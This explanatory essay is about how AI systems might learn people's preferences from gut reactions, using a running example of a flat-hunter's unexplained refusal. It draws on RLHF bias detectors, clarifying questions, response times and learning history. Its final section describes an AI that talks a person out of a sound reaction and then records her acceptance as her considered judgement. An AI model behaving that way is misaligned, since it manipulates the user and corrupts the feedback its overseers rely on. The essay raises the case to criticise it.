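The number ψ (psi) measures how hard self-control is. The doughnut is worth −1 and the smoothie is worth 1 − ψ, so the person takes the smoothie only if ψ is at most 2.

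If ψ is 3, the smoothie is worth −2, and the person eats the doughnut. Now suppose she is ordering today for tomorrow, and a day's delay multiplies automatic rewards by 0.6 and deliberate ones by 0.99. The doughnut is then worth −0.99 and the smoothie 0.99 − 3 × 0.6 = −0.81, so she orders the smoothie. A person with one stable reward function and a constant discount rate would not switch, so the switch is evidence of a conflict.

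Peysakhovich simulated people walking around a grid that contained both snacks. Those who started near the doughnut ate it. An AI that assumed a single reward function concluded that they liked doughnuts, and would have offered them more. An AI with the correct two-system model learned that only the automatic reward favoured doughnuts. However, the two-system model has two versions, which differ in whether the automatic system foresees later self-control. An AI that used the wrong version sometimes made the same mistake as the first AI.

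The model can identify what would make a person better off only because Peysakhovich assumes that the deliberate rewards are the true ones. This is reasonable for doughnuts, whose harm comes too late to shape a quick reaction, but it could badly mislead an AI about the flat. Suppose the flat-hunter's deliberate reward for taking it is 2, because of the rent, the large rooms and the tram, and her automatic reward is −3. Refusing scores zero on both. If ψ is 1, taking the flat is worth 2 − 3 = −1, and she refuses. The AI could infer all these numbers correctly, count only the 2, and help her overcome her recoil. If the recoil came from damp, the AI would have ignored information that her deliberate judgement lacked.

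Precautions against an impulse are better evidence that a person disowns it. Peysakhovich mentions people who pay a trainer to force them out of bed at six in the morning. If the flat-hunter asks to view flats without an agent because she knows accents put her off, the AI has good reason to treat that reaction as an error, much more than a hasty refusal would give it.

### Bias detectors

Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, using the Boltzmann model with the same β for every choice. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead set β separately for each choice. They ask a second language model to estimate the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then calculate

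β = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

θ (theta) is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a choice with a D of 0.2 has a β of 0.998, and one with a D of 0.6 has a β of 0.002 and is almost ignored.

They used two data sets. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 covering 29. A typical item describes Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Many people choose the second, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For each question, the researchers created three labels that preferred the biased answer and one that preferred the correct answer. They then trained models on these labels and tested them on new questions:

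| Data set | Correct before training | After training with a fixed β | After training with β lowered for suspected bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRU | About 41% | 9–10% | 49.2% |
| CogBias | 42.4% | About 2% | 67.6% |

With a fixed β, the models learned the majority's mistakes. Lowering β for suspect labels prevented this. On CogBias, it still helped when biased labels outnumbered correct ones five to one (53.5% versus 1.8%). On BRU, the improvement over the untrained model could be due to chance, since the test had only 21 questions.

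The method depends on an accurate detector. On the 21 types of bias in CogBias where the detector was right more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. On the four types where it was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point.

All the test questions had known answers, which CogBias also used to choose θ and k, and to reverse the detector's scores for biases it tended to get backwards. Nobody has an answer key for the flat-hunter's recoil. CogBias left out stereotyping, classing it as a social bias rather than a cognitive one, so the results don't show whether the detector would recognise a prejudice against an accent.

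Horter and colleagues did not test reactions that are sound but unexplained. Their detector is given the question, the two answers and the person's choice. If it were given the listing for a large, cheap flat beside a tram stop and told that the woman had refused it on a feeling, it might well rate the refusal as biased, because all its information would favour the flat. At a D of 0.6, her warning about the damp would get almost no weight. Researchers could test for this by giving a detector a mix of hunches that later proved correct, such as those of the nurses who sensed infections in newborn babies, and hunches that proved wrong. A good detector should not score the correct ones as biased just because no reasons came with them.

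The researchers acknowledge that it may be paternalistic for a language model to reinterpret what people say they prefer. They reply that they do this only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That is a good defence for the Linda problem, but it doesn't cover tastes, or hunches in a field the person knows well.

Lowering β can still be a sensible response to doubt, if the AI then stays uncertain. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low. Suppose the flat-hunter mistakenly picks a flat that is 2 points worse for her than the alternative. If β is 1, the Boltzmann model gives this choice a probability of 12% under her true preferences. If β is 3, the probability is only 0.25%, so the AI will nearly rule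 out her true preferences after one mistake. A lower β keeps more explanations open, which gives the AI a reason to ask her about the flat rather than overrule her.

### Asking the person

An AI can learn more from a question if it first works out what it needs to know. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot arm that learns to carry a cup of coffee by watching people do it. If a person always keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances, she may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the person which one it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind.

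The same check would work on flats. If every flat the woman liked had large windows, but the flats ranged from the basement to the fifth floor, she probably cares about light. She may not care about the floor, or may not have thought about it yet, and the AI could ask her which.

Merker and colleagues tested the questions on 12 people, who guided a real robot arm by hand. When the robot named the feature it was unsure about, the rewards it learned improved by about 2% of the possible range. The rewards got slightly worse when it asked for more demonstrations without explanation or first showed the person what it would do. Much of the advantage came from how the researchers weighted the demonstrations. When they gave all three groups the same weighting, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature didn't make the task feel less demanding, and only five of the 12 people preferred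 it.

The study also did not test the hardest part of the problem, because the researchers told participants in advance that all four features mattered, so nobody was indifferent to the laptop, and the robot always named the right feature. In simulations with more objects on the table, they used a language model to remove features that a typical person would consider unnecessary. A filter like that could stop an AI from asking about unusual tastes, which it can't guess. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters at all.

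The form of the question also matters. Ghosal and colleagues found in simulations that when people make many mistakes, an AI learns more by asking them to choose between two options than by asking them to demonstrate what they want. For the flat-hunter, "Would you like this flat better with bigger windows?" is probably more useful than asking her to describe her ideal home. It is also safer than asking why she refused, because the women in the poster study who had to give reasons were less happy with their choices later. But asking about windows can put the idea into her head. To avoid this, the AI could mention several features, including some it has no reason to suspect.

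An AI could also ask the person how sure she feels. *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* reports an experiment in which 40 people rated how right their first answer to a reasoning problem felt, then had a chance to rethink it. The average rating was 3.86 for answers they went on to change and 5.35 for those they kept. A weak feeling of rightness may therefore help an AI predict which reactions people will abandon on reflection. But how sure someone feels can't show whether a reaction is correct, since people can feel very sure of worthless hunches.

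### Response times

Timing a choice costs almost nothing and doesn't require the person to explain anything. Most researchers who use response times start from the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for two options builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold for one of them. If *x* is how much more the person likes the first option and *a* is the threshold, then

probability of choosing the first option = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2ax))

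average time = (a ÷ x) × tanh(ax)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as *ax* grows. Suppose *a* is 1. Someone with a preference of 2 chooses the first option 98.2% of the time, and someone with a preference of 4 chooses it 99.97% of the time. It would take many choices to tell these two people apart. But the second person decides in about half the time (0.25 units, compared with 0.48), so the clock shows the difference much sooner.

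*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) tested whether response times help an algorithm learn what a person prefers, using simulations based on three sets of real choices and their timings. The algorithm identified a person's favourite option more reliably from choices and response times together than from choices alone. Response times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when preferences were weak.

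Response times can also show what a group wants on average. Suppose two tenants prefer flat A by 1 point each, and a third prefers flat B by 5. A majority chooses A, but B is better by an average of 1 point. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that response times can recover this average from a large enough group, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice.

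Their proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), which uses response times to adapt an AI to new people, fixes the threshold at one half. But people differ in how cautious they are. In the model, someone with a threshold of 2 and a preference of 2 takes about as long on average as someone with a threshold of 1 and no preference. An AI that ignored differences in caution could wrongly conclude that a cautious tenant has no preference.

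*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem by comparing each person's response times only with that person's other times. With simulated times, the method matched the standard one using 61% to 83% as much data. It did poorly with real times from 227 crowdworkers comparing AI-written texts. The workers had also been filling in other ratings, so the recorded times covered more than the choice. Agreement between workers was a better sign of a strong preference, and improved the results on a separate test by 3 percentage points. But agreement would be a poor guide to the flat-hunter's taste, since an unusual preference can be as strong as a common one.

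Models also conflict over what a fast answer means. Under the drift-diffusion model it indicates a strong preference, which an AI should give more weight, but under a two-system model it may indicate an automatic reaction, which an AI might give less. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, re-examined two sets of experiments in which one type of choice had seemed more intuitive because people made it faster. Once they allowed for how strongly people preferred one option, neither type was systematically faster. They could also make the original pattern appear or disappear by changing the options.

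A review, *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, adds that the faster of two groups may still be slow enough to have deliberated. Slow answers can also be wrong. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) gave 391 people three trick questions that invite a wrong intuitive answer, and found only a weak correlation between response time and accuracy.

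If the flat-hunter refuses within a second of entering the hall, the AI can reasonably conclude that she dislikes something a lot. It can't tell from her speed whether she dislikes the damp, the dim light or the accent, because a strong prejudice prompts a refusal just as quickly as a strong, well-founded dislike.

### Bodily measurements

Bodily signals have a similar limitation. *When fixing problems kills personal development* describes how researchers used to treat activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region, as a sign of mental conflict. Later studies found that effort activates it even without conflict. Sweating in the Iowa Gambling Task was similarly ambiguous, since it may have reflected risk rather than a bad choice.

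A watch that measured the flat-hunter's pulse might show that she reacted in the hall before she said anything. This could help the AI decide which moment or room to ask her about. Her pulse would reveal little about why she reacted, though, and many people would not want a letting service to monitor their bodies.

### Learning history

A reaction deserves more trust if the person has had a chance to learn it properly. For a hunch about the world, the AI can check Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, that there are valid cues and that the person has had enough feedback to learn them. Damp has a recognisable smell, so the first condition holds. To check the second, the AI could ask the flat-hunter whether she has lived in damp flats before, and whether she ever took a flat despite a bad feeling and found out what was wrong with it.

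A single bad experience supports a gut reaction less well than many ordinary ones do. Peysakhovich mentions evidence that living through an event, such as a crash that wipes out one's savings, affects later decisions differently from reading about it. Someone who spent one miserable winter in a damp basement may recoil from every basement, including dry ones.

An AI that serves many tenants could supply the feedback that the flat-hunter lacks on flats she refused. If someone else rents one, the AI can ask the new tenant about damp a few months later and compare the answer with her recorded reaction. After twenty or thirty such flats, it would start to have evidence of how reliably her nose detects damp. Tenants with complaints may be more likely to reply, so the AI should also look for inspection reports.

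Learning history matters less when a gut reaction expresses a taste. A person doesn't need a record of successful predictions to be entitled to dislike dim rooms, although someone who has never lived in one may be wrong about how much it would bother her.

### Working through the flat-hunter's refusal

An adviser can combine these kinds of evidence by listing the possible causes of the recoil and looking for an observation that would separate each from the others:

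| Possible cause | Assumed probability | Observation | Advice if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim rooms | 30% | Ask about several features, including light | Refuse, and search for brighter flats |
| Damp | 20% | Measure the walls with a damp meter | Refuse, or bargain over repairs |
| The agent's accent | 20% | Visit again with a different agent | Take the flat |
| A bad mood from the rain | 20% | Visit again on a dry day | Take the flat |
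| A fault nobody has thought of | 10% | See whether she still recoils on that visit | Refuse, and keep looking for the cause |

The probabilities are invented, and for simplicity the recoil has only one cause. Suppose she loses 10 points if she takes a flat she will dislike, because she has to live there for a year, and 3 points if she misses out on one she would have liked, because she has to search for longer. She would dislike the flat in 60% of cases. She would therefore lose an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6 points if an AI talked her into taking it, but 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points if the AI accepted her refusal.

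Checking first is better than either. Suppose the question about light costs 0.1 points, the damp meter 0.2 and a second visit 0.5, and that all three give reliable answers. The AI asks about light first, which settles the matter 30% of the time. In the other 70% of cases it measures the walls. If they are dry, which leaves 50% of the original cases, it arranges a visit on a dry day with a different agent. The average cost is

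0.1 + 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.49

She doesn't need separate visits to find out whether the accent or the rain caused her reaction, since the advice about this flat is the same either way. As with boundary regret, an observation is useful only if it could change what she should do. The cause does matter for later searches, however, because the rain will pass but the prejudice may affect her reaction to flats shown by the next agent. The AI can separate the two over the following weeks by noting the weather and the agent at each viewing.

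The AI can also use these point values to decide when to stop gathering evidence. Once it has ruled out dim rooms and damp, there is a 20% chance that the flat has some other fault. Taking the flat would then lose her 2 points on average, and refusing it 2.4. If another tenant is about to sign and waiting would mean an average loss of more than 2 points, the AI should skip the second visit. Taking and refusing are so close that the choice should depend on how bad she thinks each outcome would be. If a bad year would lose her 15 points instead of 10, she should refuse.

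Real checks are less reliable than this. A meter can miss damp behind a wardrobe, and she may blame the light because the AI mentioned it. The recoil may also have two causes, since a dim flat could be damp as well. The calculation also leaves out the harm to the agent if she refuses to deal with him because of his accent.

### Talking people out of sound reactions

An AI that argues well may do more harm than one that misreads a refusal. It can always produce another reason to take the flat, while the flat-hunter has only a feeling to weigh against those reasons. If she gives in, she may be less satisfied with her choice, like the women who chose the funny posters, and she will also be bound by a lease. Horter and colleagues warn that people may accept a language model's answers with little questioning.

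Persuasion also makes the evidence less reliable. If the AI persuades her to accept the flat and then records her acceptance as her reflective judgement, it will seem to have corrected a mistake. A bias detector trained on many such cases would rate unexplained refusals as more likely to be mistakes, because its training data would seem to show that people usually abandon them when they think again. The AI should therefore record her reaction before giving its own opinion, and ask her months later how she likes the flat. It should also tell her what its checks have not ruled out, for example by saying that the walls are dry where it measured them but that it still doesn't know why she recoiled.

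Saying nothing would leave any prejudice in place, so the AI also needs a way to challenge her. Without arguing for a particular flat, it could point out, for instance, that she has refused four of the five flats shown by agents with that accent and only one of the six others. She might recognise a prejudice and ask for help avoiding it, or she might reply that the four agents all work for the same company, which mostly lets basements.
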